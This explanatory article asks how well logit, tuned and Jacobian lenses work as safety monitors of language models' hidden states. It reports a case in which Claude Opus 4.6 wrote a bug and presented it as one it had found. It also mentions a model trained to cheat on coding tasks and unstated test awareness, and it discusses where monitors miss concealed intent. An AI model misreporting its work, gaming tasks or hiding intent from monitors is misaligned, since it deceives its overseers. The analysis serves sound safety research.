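# How trustworthy are vocabulary projections of hidden states as safety monitors?

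## How hidden states become words, and what a safety monitor needs

A vocabulary projection, or lens, is a method for reading a language model's internal state as words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, reworks those numbers over dozens of steps called layers, and converts the result into a next word only at the end. A lens converts the numbers from an earlier layer into a ranked list of words, called the readout. Researchers have used readouts since 2020 to study how models arrive at their answers. Some now propose using them as safety monitors, which would run while a model works and raise an alarm when the top words suggest deceit, a hidden goal or awareness of being tested.

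*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that shows the appeal of using the lens as a monitor. In an internal coding session at the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find a kernel bug in a body of code and failed. It then wrote a bug into the code and presented it as one it had found. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model's text turned towards this plan. It gave "fake" at the verb "add", when the model had not yet written any word that a reader would connect with deception. In another experiment, the lens's top words in the middle layers included "secretly" as a model trained to cheat on coding tasks began to answer an ordinary request.

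An overseer can infer less from this than it may seem. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, where it described the results, and when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail scenario, where the likeliest explanation is that the model had registered the staging. So the same word can relate to the model's own act, somebody else's text, or the test. The readout doesn't show which, because it lists words without showing how they are connected. Gurnee and colleagues make this point with a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which does not show how the three belong together. If the lens translates correctly, an overseer who sees "fake" has grounds to think that something at this point in the text involves fakery, but has to check the transcript to find out what.

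### From a prompt to the next word

In an example from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, according to *jspace-lenses*, a public collection of ready-made lens files.

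From here on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state, written h_ℓ for layer ℓ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing models from the inside, set out the update in two steps. In slightly simplified notation:

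h_mid = h_ℓ + attention(h_ℓ)

h_(ℓ+1) = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. At the word "is", it compares that position with every earlier one, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mix of their information. This makes what the model has computed at "webs" available at "is". The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Researchers often think of it as a memory that takes in a pattern and returns an associated fact. To reach "8" this way, the model has to identify the animal that spins webs. "Spider" is then an intermediate concept, meaning that the model needs it to reach the answer, but it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

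After the last layer, L, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a next token. Normalization comes first and rescales the vector to a standard overall size. Then the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, called a logit, and the score is high when the vector points in the direction of that row. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only "8", "6" and "4", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. In one line:

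p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

The model picks a token from p, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the token after that.

### The same conversion at an earlier layer

Nothing in the arithmetic ties this last step to the last layer. A hidden state from layer 15 of Llama has the same 4,096 numbers as one from the end. And since layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, some of what stands there halfway may still stand there at the output. The general form of a vocabulary projection is therefore

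softmax(W_U norm(M h_ℓ))

where M is a map chosen for the layer. It may be a matrix, or a matrix together with a constant vector to add. The three main lenses (the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens) differ in M.

A map is useful because W_U fits the coordinates of the last layer, and a middle layer may use different ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the Jacobian lens, describes early states as close to the input token and final states as going straight to vocabulary scores, while the states between them are "computational, but not directly verbal".

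The older alternative is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect one property. *Lenses*, a teaching text by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), explains that probing needs a separate classifier for each layer and labels fixed beforehand, whereas the logit lens, the first of the family, reuses the model's own output head. This matters a good deal for an overseer, who then doesn't have to guess in advance which concept to look for.

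Whatever M is, the formula produces a list of words from any vector, including noise, because softmax always produces probabilities that add up to one and a ranking always has a top entry. Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts of their lens largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The list also looks like a next-token forecast but isn't necessarily one. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a protocol for comparing how models register danger, treats the Jacobian lens readout as content that the model could put into words later.

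### Scoring a readout

A person can look over a list of words, but an automatic monitor needs a number and a threshold. One option is the total probability that the lens gives to a fixed set of telltale words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses this method with several word sets. Gurnee and colleagues instead took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe".

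Four measures recur in the literature. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum over all tokens of p_t log(p_t / q_t), and is zero only when the two are identical. Researchers use it to compare a readout with the model's actual output, or the model's output before and after they alter a hidden state. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

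AUC can make a monitor look better than it is when true cases are rare. Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens score with the output of a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained to describe a hidden state in prose and rebuild the state from the description. Among roughly 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, the autoencoder method flagged 198 as showing unstated awareness of a test. On those 198 and a sample of 594 others, the lens score reached an AUC of 0.853. This figure measures agreement with another imperfect tool rather than with an established truth.

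Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. In the sample, it would give about 158 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Over all 94,000 positions, it would give the same 158 correct alarms but about 4,700 false ones, so roughly one alarm in thirty would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.17 percent.

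### What a monitor has to deliver

A lens that is to serve as a monitor has to meet four demands, and success at one says little about the others.

For a safety monitor to rely on a vocabulary projection, the projection's words have to name what the hidden state carries. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. He regards the Jacobian lens as a useful approximation, but expects it to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there.

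The model must also use what the words name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing work from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in models, and they urge caution about what can be concluded from its presence alone. Zhang and colleagues give one reason for caution, which is that a later layer can cancel a strong signal. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden state and watching the output. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component with "ant" in the prompt about webs, the answer changed from "8" to "6". A word that merely accompanies bad behaviour might be enough for a monitor as long as the two keep occurring together. But they may not do so after further training or in an unfamiliar setting, so it is safer to watch a word for something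 the behaviour depends on.

A monitor must also rarely miss dangerous content. This requirement is the hardest to test, because a missed case looks like a harmless one. Researchers get around this problem by using model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known secret or flaw. However, a planted secret may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises on its own.

Alarms must also be right often enough that people keep acting on them. The arithmetic above shows how strict this requirement is when true cases are one in several hundred.

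Reading a model well enough for research is easier than monitoring it for safety. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses, they chose prompts whose intermediate concept they already knew, picked one position to read, and counted a success if the word appeared among the top k at any layer. That is a reasonable test of whether a lens can show a concept, but an overseer doesn't know the word, the position or the layer in advance. Reading the top 25 words at 25 layers over a transcript of a thousand tokens produces 625,000 entries, and words like "fake" or "hidden" will appear among them for innocent reasons, such as a short story or code with hidden form fields. Researchers can also set aside readouts that make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues report finding some, but an overseer must decide how to handle every one.

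A lens also has to beat simpler methods. A commenter under Nanda's review tested a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a version that follows hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this on held-out data. A baseline that only counts words in the text scored 0.690, and the gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. One informal test on one small model can't settle whether lenses beat simpler methods, but the comparison is the right one because a lens adds safety only where it catches what a reader of the transcript would miss.

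### Three kinds of unstated content

Researchers call a concept unverbalized when the model represents it but doesn't write it in its output or visible reasoning. A lens can work much better for some unverbalized concepts than for others.

In the most favourable case, the model could state the concept but does not. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The copy contained nothing about fruit, but in the middle of the word "crookedly" the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. "Spider" in the prompt about webs is another example.

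Other concepts have no single-token name, and a lens can only list entries in the vocabulary. In the blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens showed "black", the first piece of "blackmail". A person who knows the scenario can complete the word, but a program that searches for "blackmail" finds nothing, and searching for "black" instead would also flag unrelated uses, such as a mention of a black car.

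Vocabulary projections are least useful as monitors when the model uses information in a form it cannot report. When Claude was told to continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some running measure of line length. Yet the lens readout showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared at twenty positions. The information was present both times, but only the question brought it into a form that the lens could show. A safety monitor can't rely on such questions, because nobody would know to ask about a scheme that nobody suspects. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced into a fixed routine might also be missing from the readout. Partly for this reason, they do not call monitoring with the lens sufficient.

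## The logit lens: reading a middle layer with the output matrix

The simplest way to read a middle layer is to treat its hidden state as if it came from the last one. This is the logit lens. The map M is then the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and the general formula shrinks to

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

To read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, a researcher runs the model on a text, saves the hidden state at a chosen position after that layer, passes it through the model's own output step, and sorts the vocabulary by score. The method needs no training. Papers usually show the results as a grid of layers and positions, with the top word in each cell.

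The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method and the name "logit lens" in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, an older language model, that had used essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

### What the 2020 post found in GPT-2

Nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the first layers, the readout was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". In later layers, it showed words of the right part of speech or style, and then words that fitted the context, though some of these stages were missing at some positions. The readout converged on the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", it went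 from "oreceptor" to "oregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", it went from "million" to a comma, although the next word in the abstract was "billion".

The top word alone shows only part of this process, so Nostalgebraist also tracked the rank that each layer gave to the model's eventual choice. By the middle layers, this word was usually near the top of the list. One of the exceptions was a prompt that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the last few layers, so someone reading the middle layers would have missed it.

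The post showed plots for a handful of passages. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, added statistics for the same GPT-2 and three newer models. They found that roughly 60 to 80 percent of the top words in early layers are no longer the top word at the output. They had to use a lens with a trained correction to measure this. With the plain logit lens, most top words in the early layers came from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because most of the vocabulary is outside that thousand, so a lens that fails to decode the state will usually produce a rare token. If they are right, the nonsense in early layers comes from the reading method and tells us little about what the model is doing.

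The input token's quick disappearance puzzled nostalgebraist most. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores, so before the first layer the lens more or less returns the input token. After a single layer, the readout already looked more like the final output than like the input, and the input token almost never ranked first again. One might expect the readout to change gradually from input to output across the layers.

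A commenter objected that KL divergence isn't a distance. It changes when the two distributions swap places, so a jump that is large in one direction can be small in the other. Nostalgebraist repeated the plots with the input as the reference point. The jump was still there but much smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. The first "plasma" in the other prompt kept an especially high rank. A monitor that reads only the top 25 tokens would miss a token at rank 300, even though it is in the top one percent of the vocabulary and the model may well be keeping it for later use.

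### Why a middle layer is readable at all

A model could do exactly what GPT-2 does and still be unreadable with the logit lens. Nostalgebraist suggests one in which every layer begins by rotating the hidden state in some arbitrary way. The rotation loses no information, and the rest of the layer can compensate for it, but multiplying the hidden state by W_U no longer gives a meaningful result.

Two features of ordinary training work against this. Layers add to the residual stream, so a layer with little to contribute can leave the vector almost unchanged, and the coordinates stay the same unless there is some reason to change them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the model's weights. One change of size ten adds 100 to the penalty, while ten changes of size one add only 10 in total, so training favors many small steps over one large one. A state near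 the end of the model has only a few small steps left, so it is already close to the output's coordinates.

The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". It lists the lens's top eight words from layer 15 to layer 30. The lower layers in this range gave "been", "not" and "a", all of which can follow "has". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is a poor continuation of "has", so the logit lens can evidently show an intermediate concept as well as a forecast of the next word. But it showed this one only about three quarters of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens gave "spiders" on the same prompt at layer 21, which suggests that the concept was already present in a form the output matrix could not decode.

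### A wrong word with a high probability

The logit lens can miss a concept or, worse, show a different one in its place. A toy model with two numbers per hidden state, three words in its vocabulary and no normalization shows how the second error can happen. The rows of its unembedding matrix are cat (1,0), dog (0,1) and lie (−1,0), and a word's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state.

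Suppose a middle layer stores the concept "lie" as h = (0,2). Later layers rotate it 90 degrees to (−2,0) by adding (−2,−2).

| Word | Score at the middle layer | Probability | Score after the rotation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.11 | −2 | 0.02 |
| dog | 2 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.12 |
| lie | 0 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.87 |

At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "dog" a probability of 0.79, but the model then writes "lie" with probability 0.87. An overseer couldn't detect the error from the readout, because "dog" is an ordinary word and well ahead of the alternatives. A string of rare fragments would at least have made the overseer suspicious. A higher probability wouldn't be reassuring either, since "dog" gets 0.96 with h = (0,4) and is still wrong.

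More data doesn't help, because the mistake is the same every time. The lens decodes every state that this layer uses for "lie" as "dog", so a monitor that searches for "lie" there will find nothing, even in a thousand transcripts of a lying model. But a mistake this regular is easy to correct. If M is the 90-degree rotation, the lens reads (−2,0) and gives the right word.

In real models, the coordinates of the hidden state differ from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call this representational drift in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They compared the covariance matrices of the layers in Pythia 12B, an open research model. These matrices record how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together, and they were less alike the further apart two layers were. The final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses, often differed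 sharply from the ones just before it. Drift may partly explain why the logit lens does badly on whole model families such as GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT.

### What the probability means

The numbers in a readout have an exact meaning. If F_ℓ stands for the update that takes h_ℓ to h_(ℓ+1), the model's actual output is

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_(L−1)))

The logit lens deletes every F, so its probability for a word is the probability that the model would write that word next if all the later layers added nothing. In the toy model, the later layers add (−2,−2), which the lens leaves out. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits".

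The later layers were always running during training, so nothing directly pushed a middle layer to give sensible probabilities by itself. Such a number therefore may not show how strongly the model believes something at that depth, although the 2020 post spoke of what GPT "believes" after each step. Replacing the missing updates with zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Belrose and colleagues point out that the updates may be far from zero on average, and that the model may rely on that average as a constant.

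Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the readouts behave like beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't drift in a direction that an observer can predict, since the agent could have made the same prediction and already adjusted them. If the lens gave "the" an average probability of 0.2 percent at some layer while the model's output gave it 4 percent, an observer could predict that the probability would usually rise. They averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo 2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means roughly that the lens gave a typical output word 16 to 32 times too little probability. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model is 75 times the size of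 the other. GPT-Neo is a hard case for the logit lens, so the bias may well be smaller in other models. Even so, this result is reason enough not to take the lens's probabilities at face value on an unfamiliar model.

A score of 0.87 for "lie" is therefore the probability of "lie" as the next word when the later layers' updates are deleted, not a measure of the model's confidence that it is lying. A threshold of 0.5 also means something different at layer 12 than at layer 30, because the lens deletes different updates at each layer. An overseer can still use the score as a warning sign, but has to set the threshold for each layer from examples where the truth is known. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10.

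### Naming weights and directions

The unembedding matrix can be applied to any vector of the right length, so researchers also use it to label parts of a model. For a direction d, the scores W_U d show which words would become more likely if d were added to the residual stream just before the output. Zhang and colleagues describe neurons in the feed-forward blocks whose output weights favour related words such as "press", "news" and "media". Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, list extensions to the attention matrices and to the gradients that change a model in training. The projection is also a standard way to label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that splits a hidden state into a few active features. Each feature has a direction, and the website Neuronpedia lists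 the words that score highest and lowest for it, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows. Researchers use the same method to label steering vectors, which they add to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses this check on SAE directions for topic, formality and sentiment.

These labels have the same weakness as the lens. In the toy model, the middle-layer direction (0,1) would get the label "dog", but adding it to the hidden state would make the model more likely to write "lie".

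Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the projection gives an SAE feature a coherent label. They counted a label as coherent if the top ten words were similar in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and the scores were concentrated on a few words. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers, but more than half passed in the last layer. The shares depend on the cutoffs, but the pattern across layers held when Liu and Deng changed the cutoffs. Many of Llama's early features did match a coherent set of words when they compared the features with the input matrix instead, so these features seem to recognize incoming tokens.

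When a feature passes, its label reflects its effect on the output. Liu and Deng switched off labelled features one at a time and measured how much the score of the label's top word changed. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off the labelled feature changed that score more than switching off an unlabelled feature of matching size. Features that fail may still matter, since a feature can affect where the model attends without favouring any word.

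The labels are also biased towards English. In a study of slang in Gemma 2 9B, *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that features that responded to informal Hebrew or Russian but not to English slang often still projected to English words. The paper uses the labels only as supporting evidence. An overseer who chose which features to watch by searching their labels for "deceive" would rely on the labels much more heavily.

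## The tuned lens: a trained correction for each layer

The logit lens's errors are regular, so a map fitted to enough examples can correct much of the error. In 2021, Nostalgebraist tried a smaller fix that kept the model's last layer between the hidden state and the output matrix, but it only partly worked on GPT-Neo. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer and called the result the tuned lens.

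### The map and its training

For layer ℓ, the tuned lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

where A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ, the learned bias, is a constant vector. The matrix converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. The bias stands in for the average of the later layers' updates, which the logit lens sets to zero.

In the toy model above, a 90-degree rotation let the lens read "lie" correctly. Adding a bias of (−2,−2) to the stored state (0,2) also works, since it gives the same result, (−2,0). But the bias is added to every state, so the empty state (0,0) becomes (−2,−2), and the lens then gives "lie" a probability of 0.96.

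To train the maps, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on ordinary text, and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence from the model's final output distribution to the lens's distribution at the same position. The model's own output serves as the label, so the text needs no annotation, and training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't know. Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65 million tokens. The text came from held-out parts of each model's training data where these were available, and otherwise from the Pile, a public text collection. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

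The maps are also fairly small. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for that layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new unembedding matrices, but these needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

### What the correction gained

The tests covered the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families, and models as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters. The main measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case, and a much smaller systematic error in its average probabilities. Belrose and colleagues plot both improvements by layer and give no overall figure, but a sample passage illustrates the difference. On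 GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible predictions well before that.

Some evidence suggests that the maps correct for representational drift. A map trained on one layer usually works on neighboring layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, this loss grew as the two layers' covariance matrices became less alike (rank correlation −0.78). Directions that strongly affect the lens's readout also tend to affect the model's output.

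Later work found similar gains on text. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. When the model had to give "worst" as the opposite of "best", the lens showed the relevant computation six layers earlier than the logit lens did. Some of that difference could come from the lens predicting the answer rather than reading what the model has already computed, since training on outputs rewards a lens for showing "worst" as soon as anything in the state suggests it.

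The gains don't extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where a language model receives image information. Interpretability improved by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language model and image encoder and got worse for the other three. One likely reason is that the model doesn't generate text at those positions, so its output there is a poor guide to the image's content.

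Belrose and colleagues also used both lenses to label weights in a small Pythia model, and scored each label by how similar its top words were to one another. For one set of attention weights, the average score was 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens. When they shuffled the weights at random, the scores were 0.070 and 0.116. Shuffled weights therefore looked as coherent through the tuned lens as real weights did through the logit lens, so a list of related words is weaker evidence of content when it comes from a tuned lens.

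### Skipping ahead to the output

A tuned lens is trained to predict what the model will write. FAR and EleutherAI, the research groups behind the method, maintain the *Tuned Lens* software library and accurately describe the readout there as the best prediction that can be made from a layer. This is a problem for an overseer, who wants to know what the hidden state carries now.

Suppose a middle layer has computed "color" and "Mars" but not yet the answer. After states like this one, suppose the model's output gives "red" an average probability of 60 percent and "Mars" 2 percent. The average KL divergence is lowest when the readout equals the average output, so the ideal tuned lens gives these same probabilities and ranks "red" first, even though no layer has computed it yet.

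Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the lenses on a prompt that requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens, whose matrix is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on present and later final states, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments below 58 percent of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent onward. "Mars" also appeared in some of its layers, but ranked below predictions of the output.

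The early "red" may not even mean that the model was close to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens detects which kind of token is coming and then gives the most likely token of that kind. "Red" is a common color word, so a lens that had detected only "color" might show it too. Testing a prompt whose answer is a rarer color would help distinguish these explanations. An overseer therefore can't treat a correct word at an early layer as proof that the model had reached the answer by that layer.

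Other prompts gave the same result, though the output looked less impressive. When the model read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, it showed whitespace.

Gurnee and colleagues then scored the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The tuned lens came last overall, and it recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts on the association and poetry prompts. They read the lenses at positions where the next token was a period in the association prompts and a newline in the poetry prompts. A lens that predicts the next token well will rank that token first, whatever else the state contains.

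These tests come from the team that invented the competing Jacobian lens. The prompts are designed so that the intermediate is never the output, which excludes the tuned lens's main strength, predicting the output. The same paper found the tuned lens best at this at every depth and the Jacobian lens worst. But a monitor has to find what the output leaves out, so the choice of prompts seems fair for testing monitors.

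Gurnee and colleagues attribute the skipping to a training objective that is "correlational rather than causal". Nanda argues similarly in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that a map fitted by regression predicts what the final layer will probably hold, given the current hidden state. If that state represents basketball, for example, the prediction also includes associated concepts that later layers have yet to compute.

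I​n one special case, though, the two kinds of map coincide. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* works out the affine map that best predicts a target y from a hidden state h when the loss is squared error:

A = Cov(y,h) Cov(h)^(−1)

b = mean(y) − A mean(h)

Cov(y,h) measures how the target and the state vary together, so this map is purely correlational. Yet if hidden states were normally distributed, A would exactly equal the average effect of a small change in h on y, the kind of matrix the Jacobian lens uses. So correlation can't fully explain the skipping. Real hidden states aren't normally distributed, and the tuned lens has a bias and minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error. It also targets only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also includes later ones. Nobody has yet determined how much each of these factors contributes.

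### Frequent words in the early layers

If the hidden state h is uncorrelated with y, A is zero and the formula for b gives the average of y, so the map returns the average output for every input. Similarly, a lens trained with the KL loss that can't use the hidden state does best by giving each token its average probability, which puts words such as "the" at the top.

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign each token vectors that point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the two lenses gave very different readouts. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the learned bias, so the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came almost entirely from a term that is the same for every input. The training method may partly explain this. If the matrix starts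 as the identity, a short training run may barely change it where adjusting the bias offers an easier gain. The result therefore doesn't prove that early states contain nothing a better map could read.

This finding matters for the study of model depth by Gupta and colleagues, which relies on tuned lenses. They ranked tokens by frequency in English Wikipedia and recorded the top token at each layer for text cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about 33 percent at the output. The other three models showed a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make "statistical guesses" from token frequencies because they have little context, and that later layers refine these guesses.

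A lens whose output didn't depend on the hidden state would also fill the early layers with frequent words. It would show the same top word at every position, so it can't explain the roughly one quarter of positions where the top word was rarer, but at most it could explain all the rest. If that word were "the", the lens would be correct early whenever the model was going to write "the". This would help explain why determiners reached first place at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20.

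Gupta and colleagues recognized that the lens might produce the effect and offered three replies. One is that an artifact of training would appear at every layer, because every map has the same loss, whereas frequent words dominate only the early layers. But the bias should matter most in the early layers, where the hidden state contains the least information about the next token.

They also compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average probability at the output. The two matched closely for the tuned lens, and they take this as evidence that the lens doesn't favor frequent words. But a lens that always returned the average output would pass this test perfectly.

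Their third check is more informative. They retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. If the bias could set every word's score separately, the best constant readout would now give "the" about a thousandth of its usual probability, and "the" should no longer have been a top word. But it remained the second most common top word in the early layers, which makes it less likely that the bias alone produces the pattern. The bias could still explain it, because the bias has only a few thousand numbers with which to set the scores of tens of thousands of tokens, and raising "a", "of" and "and" may also raise "the".

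None of the three checks sets the bias b_ℓ to zero and counts the frequent words again, or decodes b_ℓ alone to see which words it gives. Either test would be easy. Until someone runs one on the models in the study, the frequent words are weak evidence that the model is guessing. The result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not carry over to those models, but it is a good reason to check. An overseer with a tuned lens can also decode b_ℓ alone to test any suspicious word, since a word that ranks high without a hidden state is not evidence about the model.

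Other results in the study are more reliable. When Pythia 6.9B recalled a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. A constant can't produce this order, because the tokens differ from fact to fact.

### When the answer is a lie

A tuned lens with zero loss would be useless for catching lies, because its readout at every layer would equal the model's output distribution, which the overseer can see without a lens.

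Suppose a model knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra but is about to write "Sydney" to mislead someone. Its middle layers may carry "Canberra", the intention to mislead, and some early preparation for "Sydney". The loss rewards the lens for showing only the preparation for "Sydney". The better the lens predicts the output, the earlier the layer at which "Sydney" dominates the readout, and the less visible "Canberra" and the intention to mislead become, though these are what the overseer is looking for. Retraining the lens on transcripts of lying models would make this worse, because "Sydney" would then be the target. When the model answers honestly, showing the output early hides less from the overseer, because the model at least believes the answer.

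The same applies to words that reveal a plan without being part of the text, such as "fake", which the Jacobian lens showed when Claude Opus 4.6 planted a bug. Training a lens to predict the next token does not reward it for ranking "fake" highly there unless the model is about to write that word.

One experiment suggests that the tuned lens can still do better than this. Belrose and colleagues gave models a series of worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy on a test of sentence meaning peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance at the output, so the lens showed better answers than the models finally gave. This may have worked because the lens was imperfect. It was trained on ordinary text, where a state that points to the right answer usually leads to it, so its predictions didn't account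 for later layers following the bad examples. The result is encouraging, but a model that lies on purpose, rather than copying wrong examples, may prepare the false answer much earlier.

### Questions that suit the tuned lens

The training target is an advantage when the question is about the output itself, such as the layer at which the model settles on its answer. Belrose and colleagues define a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top word stops changing, and propose it as a measure of the prompt's difficulty. They tested this on 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B from different stages of training, noting when the model's answer to each question became fixed. On all eleven tasks they report, questions that the model learned later tended to have a greater prediction depth. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on eight of them. On a task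 about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, so the logit lens would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Gupta and colleagues found evidence independent of the lens that such readings can be right. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens ranked the permitted answers at the top by the middle layers, after which the model narrowed them to one. To check this, they copied the hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but from a certain layer on it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated. The lens missed the switch in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't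 an option, stayed near the top.

Researchers can also detect malicious prompts from how predictions change across layers. A lens trained on a base model often works on its fine-tuned versions. For these purposes, the tuned lens is the better choice in model families such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens often fails.

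## The Jacobian lens: reading by average effect on later words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues build the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, by measuring how a small change in a hidden state affects the states at the end of the model. They use the average of these measurements as the map M. Each measurement is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. The J-lens doesn't learn from the model's outputs, unlike a tuned lens, which tends to show the output because it is trained on it.

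### From a nudge to a matrix

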